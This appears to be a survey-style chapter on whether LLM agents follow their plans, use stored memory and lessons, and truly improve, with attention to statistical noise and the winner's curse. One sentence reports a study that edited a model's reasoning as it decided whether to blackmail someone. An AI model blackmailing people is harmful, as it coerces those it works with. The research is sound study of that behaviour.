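An agent that follows its plan perfectly might have done the same things without it. A better test is to change the plan and see whether the actions change. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formalises this test. The tester replaces one step *sₖ* in the agent's reasoning with a contradictory step *s′ₖ*, has the agent regenerate everything after it, and compares the outcomes. In the mug example, the tester could change "look in the cabinet" to "look under the bed". If the agent still goes to the cabinet, that line of the plan was not controlling its behaviour.

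*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of altering plans across 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models. The standard plan has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code and validate the fix. Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini went through most of these steps, while two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and edited it. When the plan put the edit before the test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. When the plan left out the test, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote one anyway, though less consistently than they did with no plan.

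The plan therefore had some influence, but much of the behaviour came from habits the models learned in training. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and repeating the plan every five steps raised it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely, yet its success rate fell sharply without one, so a plan can help an agent that doesn't follow it step by step. People supplied these plans, so the experiment tests how well agents follow instructions and only indirectly how closely they follow their own plans.

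Training can make agents better at following plans. Paglieri and colleagues' agent followed human-written plans more reliably after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. When a person supplied the plans, it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it never managed by itself.

When altering a plan has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers edited a model's reasoning as it decided whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model changed the decision relatively little, while alternatives sampled from the model itself at the same point had much larger effects. A model may treat a sentence it didn't write as a mistake and correct it, so such edits can make a plan seem less influential than it is.

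Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the model instead. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange in which the agent had written its plan, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action:

difference = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Here, *h* is a long list of numbers that describes the activity, and the difference is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-70B on household tasks, the difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The plan may still have mattered after the first action, because the agent's later reasoning, which stayed in both versions, may have repeated parts of it. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time.

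Mehta and Datta also ran agents with shortened histories. The agents succeeded in 56.7% of runs with the full history, but in only 22.0% with just the instructions and the four most recent messages. Adding the plan back to the shortened history did not help, with a success rate of 20.7%. These agents seem to have needed the record of what they had seen and done more than they needed the plan.

Some systems use separate model calls for planning and acting, and the two can disagree about the current state. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports at least one such disagreement in 82.9% of the cases where the actor followed its sub-goals perfectly. An actor can therefore follow a revised plan faithfully even if it disagrees with the planner about the state that led to the revision.

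### Planning inside the model

A model can also plan without writing anything down. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In their example, the model's next line ends in "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues searched the model's internal activity for features, which are patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, even though it produces one token at a time and could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

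To test whether the model was using these two features, the researchers suppressed both and added one for "green". This changed the last word of the line, but only if they did it at the line break. The words before it also changed to lead up to the new ending. When the researchers added a planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that the model was choosing the word in advance and writing towards it.

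It is less clear how common this is. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, notes that the Anthropic team found such features in only about half of the poems it investigated. In Jacopin's experiments with two small open models, intervening at the line break had no effect, but the same kind of intervention worked at the last token before the rhyme, which is too late to shape the earlier words in the line.

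Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word early and that representation influences all the words leading up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a similar standard, which a model meets in a simple case when it writes "an" instead of "a" because it is about to write "accountant". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

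A model can also have information about a coming rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of open models, more clearly in larger ones. But changing that activity affected only Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept referring back to the rhyme word in the first line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features altered the middle of the line more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Some language models clearly can plan ahead in this way, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them do, or that those that can always do so.

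A rhyme also involves only one line of text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides evidence about longer sequences of actions, though not in a language model. Researchers edited the internal plan of an agent trained to play a box-pushing game to make the plan worse, and the agent carried out the edited plan. A similar experiment on a language model agent could show whether it has an internal plan for a whole task in addition to the plan written in its context.

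### From replanning to learning to learn

The argument that an agent learns to learn because it decomposes goals and revises its plans has several steps:

1. The agent splits its goal into sub-goals and revises them when it observes something unexpected.
2. It does better after the revision than it would have done with the old plan.
3. Therefore, it learns from experience.
4. It can do this in many kinds of task, so it has a general way of learning.
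5. Therefore, it has learned to learn.

Changing what the agent observes, as in the mug example, can establish the first step. Establishing the second requires comparing the agent with one that gets the same number of tries without the new information. If both hold, the third follows in a modest sense, because the agent has used what happened earlier in an episode to do better later in it, even if it keeps nothing after the episode ends.

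The fourth step does not establish where the general method came from. A programmer may have written it into the scaffold, as with ADaPT's rule of splitting any task that fails, or the model may have acquired it in training. The fifth step does not follow, because an agent can have a way of learning without having improved it.

A car's navigation system shows why this doesn't follow. It divides a journey into stages and, in any city on its map, calculates a new route after a wrong turn. The new route is usually better than continuing with the old one. But programmers wrote the method, and the system recalculates on its thousandth journey exactly as it did on its first. The first four steps of the argument are therefore true of the system, in the same modest sense of learning, but the conclusion is false.

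The conclusion is easier to defend if it means only that the agent has a learned adaptation rule, the third of the four claims distinguished earlier. Paglieri and colleagues' agent became better at replanning by training on many games, so experience did shape how it adapts, at least in Crafter. That skill was fixed once training ended, so revising its plan during one game would not make the agent better at revising in the next.

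A researcher would have to follow an agent over many tasks to support the stronger claim that the agent improves its own adaptation rule while in use. For example, the agent could look for an object in a series of unfamiliar buildings. In each one, it would receive a map with an error, such as a blocked corridor shown as open, so that it had to revise its plan. The researcher would count the failed moves between the discovery of the error and the first working route. For comparison, a second copy of the agent would visit the same buildings but lose its memory after each one.

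If the first agent needed six failed moves before revising its plan in the early buildings but only two in the later ones, while the copy still needed six, experience would have made the first agent better at revising. The buildings would have to differ enough that the agent couldn't improve this much just by learning a single fact, such as that the cellar always offers a way round. The agent would also have to carry lessons from one building to the next, for example by keeping notes and using them.

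## Whether agents use what they learned from past attempts

An agent with frozen weights can carry experience into later episodes only as stored text, which it may ignore. To use that experience, it has to act differently because of what the text contains. Researchers have published many rules for writing such text, and most papers report that success rises when the memory is switched on, but that result alone does not show that the agent uses what it stored.

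### Reflexion: notes on a failed attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents retry failed tasks with written criticism of their earlier attempts. The method is a loop:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, this is a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. After a failure, a model receives the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time.
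4. The scaffold adds this note to the context, keeping only the last one to three notes, and the agent starts the same task again.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a simple evaluator triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, with up to 12 attempts at each. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended 22 percentage points lower. Since both agents could retry, extra attempts alone do not explain the difference.

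In one printed example, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It takes a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then walks to desk 2, tries to use the lamp from there and fails. In its reflection, it blames the order of its plan and decides to find the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug first and then switches on the lamp. The note about the location probably helped, since the agent did not follow its own advice about the order.

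Shinn and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a written reflection is added to the record of their last attempt. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try, 60% when it could run tests and revise its code, and 68% when it also wrote reflections, a difference of four problems. Reflection did not help in the simulated shop WebShop, where the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving. Nor did it help a small model called StarChat-beta, which solved 26% of a set of programming problems with or without it.

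### Routines and lessons for other tasks

A Reflexion note concerns a single task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes a method for web agents that stores routines for later tasks. Each completed task leaves an experience, consisting of the instruction and the steps the agent took. An induction module *I* turns a set of experiences *E* into a set of workflows *W*:

I(E) → W

A workflow for an online shop might be "open My Account, open the list of orders, select the order, read the grand total". The scaffold adds the workflows to the agent's memory, which already holds instructions for basic actions such as clicking and typing. Simple workflows can become parts of more complex ones. But *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the method can learn only from successful attempts.

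*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from both successful and failed attempts. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. The model then considers why the attempt succeeded or failed, using a different prompt for each case, and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. When a new task arrives, software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions. The software adds new lessons to the store but never merges or deletes old ones.

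On WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 40.5% of tasks without memory, 44.1% with workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41.7%, 40.8% and 46.3% in the same three conditions. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone raised Gemini's score from 39.0% to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%.

The model judged its own shopping attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, though perfect verdicts worked best. They conclude that the method is robust to errors. But the result could also mean that the agent doesn't depend much on what its lessons contain, since a wrong verdict leads the model to explain why a failed attempt worked or why a successful one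 failed.

The gains have also not carried over to every newer model. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank with GPT-5.4 on six benchmarks. The average score was 45.8% without memory and between 44.2% and 45.4% with it, depending on how they arranged the tasks.

In all three methods, the contents of the memory change, but researchers wrote the procedure for storing experience and it stays fixed. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which an agent's first lesson about finding a user's information was to look for navigation links, and later lessons included checking the options against the task's requirements. The same prompts produced the early and later lessons. At best, then, these agents learn from experience, which is the second of the four claims distinguished earlier.

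### A causal test

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the content of an agent's stored experience and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Other researchers tested written plans the same way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call the dependence of behaviour on stored experience "experience faithfulness".

It helps to divide the benefit of a memory into two parts. Let S be the success rate, and let filler be meaningless text in the place where the lessons would go:

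S(lessons) − S(no memory) = [S(lessons) − S(filler)] + [S(filler) − S(no memory)]

The first bracket is the effect of what the lessons contain, and the second is the effect of everything else that comes with them, such as headings, extra instructions and the presence of a list. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks without memory and 50% with lessons. If it solves 41% with filler in place of the lessons, nine of the ten percentage points gained come from the content. If it solves 49% with filler, only one point comes from the content.

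Replacing lessons with false information is a different test, because false information can itself do harm. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), researchers replaced part of an agent's summary of its current situation with invented facts, and the agent then looked things up more often than it did with no summary at all. A drop in performance after such a replacement shows that the content matters, but showing that the original content helped requires a comparison with an agent without memory.

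### Full records matter more than lessons

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to four systems. ExpeL collects its experience in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add to theirs as they work. G-Memory serves a team of agents. Only ReasoningBank gives the agent lessons without records of earlier attempts. The study covered 13 models and nine environments, including household tasks, websites, mathematics and factual questions.

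The researchers changed full records of past attempts by emptying them, shuffling their steps, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks. They changed summarised lessons by emptying them, corrupting key words, or replacing them with strings of symbols or irrelevant statements, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles."

The table shows results for G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B on the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld:

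| Change to the memory | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| Records of the team's own attempts emptied | 71.6 |
| Records collected in advance replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6 |

The agents completed one fewer task out of 134 when the lessons were replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when they were given the wrong records. Misleading examples may have caused some of the larger drop. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%. The order of the steps therefore matters, perhaps because the agents imitate whole sequences, or because they mistake a scrambled record for a sensible one.

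Agents largely ignored the content of the lessons even in ReasoningBank, where they had no records to fall back on, so the greater usefulness of records can't be the only reason. Removing the lessons altogether lowered success in all four groups of WebArena tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made almost no difference, and in some cases success rose slightly. Results were much the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3.

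Meaningless memory items could help because of the instructions around them. The original ReasoningBank prompt tells the agent to discuss, before acting at each step, whether it wants to use each item. This may make the agent look more carefully at the current page, even if the items are worthless. This is only a guess, but a researcher could test it by keeping the items and deleting the instruction.

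### Three explanations and some exceptions

Zhao and colleagues' first explanation is that the lessons are often too general to guide an action or don't fit the current page. Poorly written lessons don't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In ExpeL, the model writes its own lessons, so a larger model should write better ones, yet changing the lessons had little effect on any of the Qwen3 models tested, which had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. However, larger models may also need the advice less.

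The second explanation concerns how the model processes its prompt. The researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. In Qwen3 models, the lessons had little influence in any layer, the records had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated in the later layers. These estimates are approximate, and they are better evidence of where the lessons lose influence than of why.

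Finally, experience adds little on some tasks because the model can already do them. With ExpeL's memory intact, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly in a test that requires combining several facts, and between 63 and 65 after each change to the records or lessons. In a second, similar test, it answered 48 correctly with its memory intact and between 43 and 47 after the changes. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

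The contrast between records and lessons also has exceptions. On GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult science and engineering questions, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in either. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, changing the records mattered less than in the household tasks.

An agent can also use its lessons without its average success rate changing, if some lessons help and others hurt. In another example, a user asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons cites one that advises against opening an order if the total is already visible, and answers $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opens a different order and answers $365.42, so the lesson seems to have changed what the agent did. The automatic judge marked the first answer wrong and the second right. That verdict is doubtful, because another example in the paper dates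 the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it can't be the one cancelled in 2022.

Irrelevant text doesn't help every agent. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave programming agents verified experience from earlier tasks, then replaced it with a passage about home-made dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat. With the passage, the three models in this comparison solved between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than without memory, which is within the range of chance. The passage reproduced none of the gains from real experience, although the two differed in length.

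Training can make an agent depend heavily on its notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach agents to save notes before the software cleared their context mid-task. After training, erasing the notes reduced success by an average of 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes from another task reduced it by 11.5. But these notes described unfinished work that the agent could no longer see, not lessons from earlier tasks.

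What a memory contains can matter more than whether it is present. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined which news outlets six models cited. A memory about houseplants had no detectable effect overall, although it sometimes changed individual models' citations. Compared with the houseplant memory, one about a Democratic identity shifted citations to the left.

### When the lesson is only luck

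An agent can also use a lesson it should have ignored. A good decision sometimes fails by chance, and a model asked to explain the failure may blame the decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested for this in 256 invented situations, each with a recurring task and two tools that do the same job.

In one situation, the better backup tool has worked in 309 of 365 runs (84.7%) and the worse one in 196 of 365 (53.7%). A scripted agent chooses the better tool, which then fails because of a temporary error. Counting this failure would lower the tool's success rate only to 84.4%, so it is still clearly the better choice for the next run.

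A model then writes a lesson about the failed run, using a lightly adapted version of the ReasoningBank prompt. A fresh session of the same model gets the full record of both tools, the result of the last run and the lesson, and picks a tool for the next run. For comparison, other sessions get an irrelevant fact or a lesson written after a success. The table gives the share of sessions that picked the worse tool, averaged over 11 models:

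| Result of the last run | Lesson about that run | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |

Replacing a success with a failure raised the share by 11.5 percentage points with the lesson and by 0.3 points with the irrelevant fact. The difference, 11.2 points, is the study's main result. Nakayashiki fixed the design and published it with a timestamp before the test began, which rules out choosing the comparison after seeing the data.

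The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. In sessions where the agent read the same lesson after a success, it picked the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The study did not test a memory that repeated the failure as a plain fact, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

Some choices of the worse tool may have been reasonable. Half of the situations included a statement that failures are independent, one-off events, and there the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half the effect was 18.1 points, but an agent could plausibly suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

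After reading its own lesson about a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one of its lessons that a single failure was "expected variance". In the backup example, Qwen's lesson was to try the other tool within the same run if the first one fails. The advice was reasonable, but in the next session Qwen applied it to the first choice of a new run. A test that planted a crude instruction in memory would have missed this problem in some models. Kimi K3 ignored a planted instruction to use the worse tool on every run, but picked that tool 12.5% of the time after reading its own lesson about a failure.

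Lucky successes of the worse tool had little effect. The models picked it again 0.4% of the time with a lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. Failures may have had more effect because the models were asked afterwards how to prevent what went wrong, which presupposes that something did. Adding three sentences instructing the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single neutral prompt for both outcomes, which also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki did not test whether these prompts would also stop a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

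These lessons pass the causal test, because changing them changes what the model does. But the model makes worse choices than it would without them, so by Mitchell's definition it hasn't learned. The results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Nakayashiki's lessons concerned the task the model was about to repeat, and the study measured a single choice instead of success on a long task, where one changed step may make no difference.

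### What a filler effect means for learning

If filler raises an agent's success rate as much as the lessons do, the memory system may still be worth using, but the improvement does not come from learning from past mistakes. An agent with no past attempts would have done equally well with a list of symbols in its prompt.

The lessons may have been too vague to test the agent's ability fairly. One genuine lesson that Zhao and colleagues print recommends refining a search that keeps returning unrelated results. A model that would do this anyway has nothing to change, so its failure to respond to this lesson doesn't show that it would ignore a more specific one. The agent might therefore learn from better lessons, but that possibility isn't evidence that it learned from the ones it had.

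The model's existing ability can explain why removing or changing the memory made little difference on the factual questions, so those tasks can't show whether agents learn from experience. That ability doesn't explain the ReasoningBank results, because removing the lessons altogether lowered success. The agents had room to improve, and filler alone produced most of the improvement.

A more informative test would use a fact that the model could not have known from training. Suppose the search box in an invented shop finds products only by their code. An agent discovers this after several failed searches and saves it as a lesson. The tester then gives one copy of the agent the true lesson, a second copy a false lesson that the box accepts only brand names, and a third copy symbols in place of a lesson. If the first copy starts by searching for codes and the second for brands, the content of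 the lesson controls how they search. If the first copy also finds products sooner than both the third copy and an agent without memory, the lesson has helped. The agent must write the original lesson from its own attempts, because a lesson from the tester would show only that the agent can follow instructions.

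## Telling improvement from noise

An agent that solves more tasks after reflecting on its failures or rewriting its prompt may not have improved. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged agent can score differently each time it takes the same test. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), one agent attempted the same 51 tasks three times and completed 30, 30 and 31 of them. Twenty tasks had different outcomes in different runs, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the totals.

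Any one task changed its outcome between two runs with a probability of about 0.26. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores on *n* such tasks is therefore √(0.26/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 times as large as that:

smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √(0.26/n)

With 33 tasks, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is 25 percentage points, or 14 if each task is run three times. If outcomes on WebArena's 812 tasks changed equally often, a single run of the whole benchmark could reliably detect a gain of about 5 points.

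False improvement can also come from sources other than sampling. A system that tries several new versions and keeps the highest scorer tends to keep a lucky one. The order of the tasks can also mislead, as in the earlier example of the invented agents A and B.

### A frozen control

In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when nothing about the agent changes. In their main test, an agent fixes bugs in short programs, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. The agent collects experience on 80 tasks over three rounds. After each round, a method uses this experience to revise the text in the agent's prompt. The new version replaces the old one if it does at least as well on 20 validation tasks. The researchers then score the agent on 40 held-out tasks, which the method never uses.

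A frozen control takes the same held-out test four times without any updates. In one run with the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the control scored 67.5%, 67.5%, 65.0% and 60.0%. Li and colleagues use these scores to define three quantities:

gain = final score − first score

band = highest frozen score − lowest frozen score

excess = gain with the method − gain of the frozen control

A result counts as an improvement only if the excess, which is the method's gain minus the control's, is larger than the band. In the same run, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions gained 7.5 points, while the control lost 7.5. The excess is 7.5 − (−7.5) = 15 points and the band is 67.5 − 60.0 = 7.5 points, so the result counts as an improvement.

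Half of that excess comes from the fall in the control's score. Subtracting the control's change is right if something affected both agents, such as a change in the company's servers, but if the control's score fell by chance, the subtraction adds that fall to the method's gain.

With DeepSeek, seven of the nine cases (three methods with three runs each) passed. But the control's score fell in all three runs, and only three of the seven would have passed if it had ended each run where it started and the bands had stayed the same. In one of the two cases that did not pass, the validation step had rejected every update, so the agent was as unchanged as the control. It still had an excess of 10 points, just within its band of 12.5.

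The band is also a fairly lenient threshold. If all the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, an update with no effect will pass roughly 15% of the time. Seven passes out of nine is far more than that, but the three methods in each run share a control, and a control that does badly by chance can make all three more likely to pass.

The pattern did not recur with two other models. Li and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent's first score differed from the control's by 10 points or more. Of the remaining cases, two of eight passed with GLM and one of seven with MiniMax. The exclusion makes sense for a GLM agent that started at 5% when the control started at 72.5%, because its 70-point excess mostly reflects the bad start. It may be too strict for a MiniMax agent that rose from 27.5% to 72.5% while the control started and ended at 37.5%. On office tasks and questions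 about manufacturing data, no DeepSeek case passed. The updates may well have helped DeepSeek fix bugs, but the results give little reason to expect the same methods to work with other models or on other kinds of task.

### Memory and the order of tasks

An agent with memory can save a lucky result as a lesson and rely on it again, whereas a frozen agent's luck on one task has no effect on the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two memory methods for web agents described in the previous section, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They ran each method three times with GPT-5-mini on 12 groups of tasks. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 pairings of method and task group, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. On one group of WebArena tasks, the best and worst runs differed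 by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The effect was also weaker with other models. In 12 comparisons per model (six groups of tasks, each run in two orders), ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven with GPT-OSS-120B and five with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all three models varied a great deal between runs, with or without memory.

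A lucky success can affect how an agent handles later tasks. One agent was asked whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport, but could not get the map website to show a route. It took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance, added 30% to estimate the road distance and answered yes. The answer was correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run it saved this lesson, the more often it retrieved it for later tasks instead of using the website's route planner.

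Ye and colleagues also changed the order of the tasks. Earlier studies had used the benchmark's order, which tends to run from easy to hard. On two of the three task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, an agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150.

In the usual task order, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena from 54.8% without memory to 56.3%. This gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and it remained uncertain after three more runs (p = 0.07). In two random orders, the agent with ReasoningBank solved 49.8% and 50.7% of tasks, on average about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Order doesn't affect the agent without memory because it starts each task afresh.

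A plausible explanation for the loss is that easy tasks let the agent fill its memory with sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones. But on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark with images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in random order than in the usual one.

#### Lessons from unclear tasks

Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons and found that many came from unclearly specified tasks or environments. In one task, the user wrote, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave general dental advice. It then saved a lesson to ask about a patient's symptoms before giving medical guidance. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a user had spent $0.00, but the grading program marked this wrong because the answer key said "0". The resulting lesson was to check whether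 the user had other accounts. Agents also wrote lessons that recommended APIs, although they could only use a browser.

To repair this, the researchers gave the model that writes the lessons the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and a prompt that ruled out unavailable methods. Success rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one random order and by 1.1 points in the other. By their calculation, this recovered 31% of the drop caused by shuffling. The agent still did worse than without memory, even though the repair used grading criteria that an agent outside a benchmark would rarely have.

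### Sharpening and acquiring

Noise can also produce false gains when researchers train a model's weights. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines the common claim that a model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. In the standard test, a problem counts as "expanded" if the original model gives no correct answer in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model gives at least one.

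Xu and colleagues applied this test to Qwen3-8B without training it between evaluations. They evaluated the model twice on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each problem. It failed to solve 25 problems in the first evaluation, but solved seven of those in the second. By this test, the model had "expanded" to 28% of its unsolved problems, although it had learned nothing.

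If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 28% chance (0.99¹²⁸) of failing 128 times in a row. It then has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in another 128 attempts. The problem would look impossible in the first evaluation and newly solved in the second, even though the model's chance of solving it had not changed.

Each of the seven "expansions" rested on a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers does not rule out noise, because 5.8% of the unsolved problems still passed across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each problem. For each problem, they used an exact statistical test to check whether the trained model succeeded more often than chance would explain, given the untrained model's results, and they corrected for testing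 many problems at once. When they left out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, the test found no improvements.

They then used the test to distinguish sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, from acquiring, in which the model becomes able to solve problems it could not solve before. The difference resembles the one between task recognition and task learning in a prompt.

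Xu and colleagues compared self-training with distillation. In self-training, the model learns from its own solutions, for example those whose answer matches the known correct one or the most common answer among several attempts. In distillation, it learns from the solutions of a stronger model, here gpt-oss-120b. There were 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had each solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Each of three distillation runs detectably improved performance on eight to 11 of these problems, while each self-training run did so on zero to two. Distillation also raised scores more overall, but a regression analysis showed that it had an extra advantage on these rarely solved problems.

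A likely reason is that the model's own solutions mostly contain methods it already uses, whereas a teacher's solutions can include new ones. But this is not firm evidence that distillation taught the model to solve problems it never could before. The untrained model had never solved ten of the 22 problems. Distillation improved five of these in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that could be chance. The training was also short, so longer self-training might achieve more.

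Self-training on solutions with correct answers raised the model's accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, but in the same run the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had solved before. An untrained model that went through the same series of evaluations typically appeared to lose eight, so noise alone doesn't explain the losses.

### The winner's curse

Many self-improving systems write several new versions of a prompt or program, test them on a small set of questions and keep the one with the highest score. That score is likely to overstate how good the version is, because choosing the highest score favors versions that got lucky on the test. Economists call this the winner's curse, since the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

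Suppose a system writes four new prompts that are all as good as the current one and tests them on 16 questions, where luck gives each new prompt's score a standard deviation of 7 points. The highest of the four scores will be, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above their true value, so the system will report an average gain of about 7 points even though the new prompts are no better. With 256 questions, the standard deviation is a quarter as large, and the false gain falls to just under 2 points.

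If the prompts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest:

average overstatement = (1 − h) × 1.03 × √(s² + e²), where h = s² / (s² + e²)

Here, *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true quality and *e* is the standard deviation due to luck. If both are 7 points, h is 0.5. The winner then appears about 10 points better than the average of the four prompts, but only about 5 of those points come from higher true quality.

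Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were better than the one they would replace. When the system reused the same 16 questions for every choice, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, had the same problem. When it started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation questions, its reported gains were 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

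A stricter rule for accepting changes can keep out useless ones. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score, in a setting where no real improvement was available. The agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of which brought no gain on separate questions. The paper's alternative compares the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. A running total starts at 1, rises by 50% each time only the new version is right, and falls by 50% each time only the old one is. The system accepts the change if the total reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or a longer series with some losses. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the agents accepted almost none under this rule.

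Accepting fewer false improvements does not necessarily produce a better agent. Hu and Tang tried three other strict rules, and none beat the usual one over whole runs. On a question-classification task, using a standard significance test led to final scores 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than the usual rule with two different models, because a strict rule also excludes real improvements that cannot yet be distinguished from luck.

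It may also help to stop earlier. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes stopping when new versions no longer bring worthwhile gains, and returning the version from before that point. In one case, this rule stopped after four of 40 rounds and returned a version that scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the version chosen after all 40.

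### Are real improvements too small to find?

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that rewrite their prompts, memories or code often stall because noisy tests cannot identify good changes, not because models fail to propose them. It reports 1,030 independent runs of seven methods with six models.

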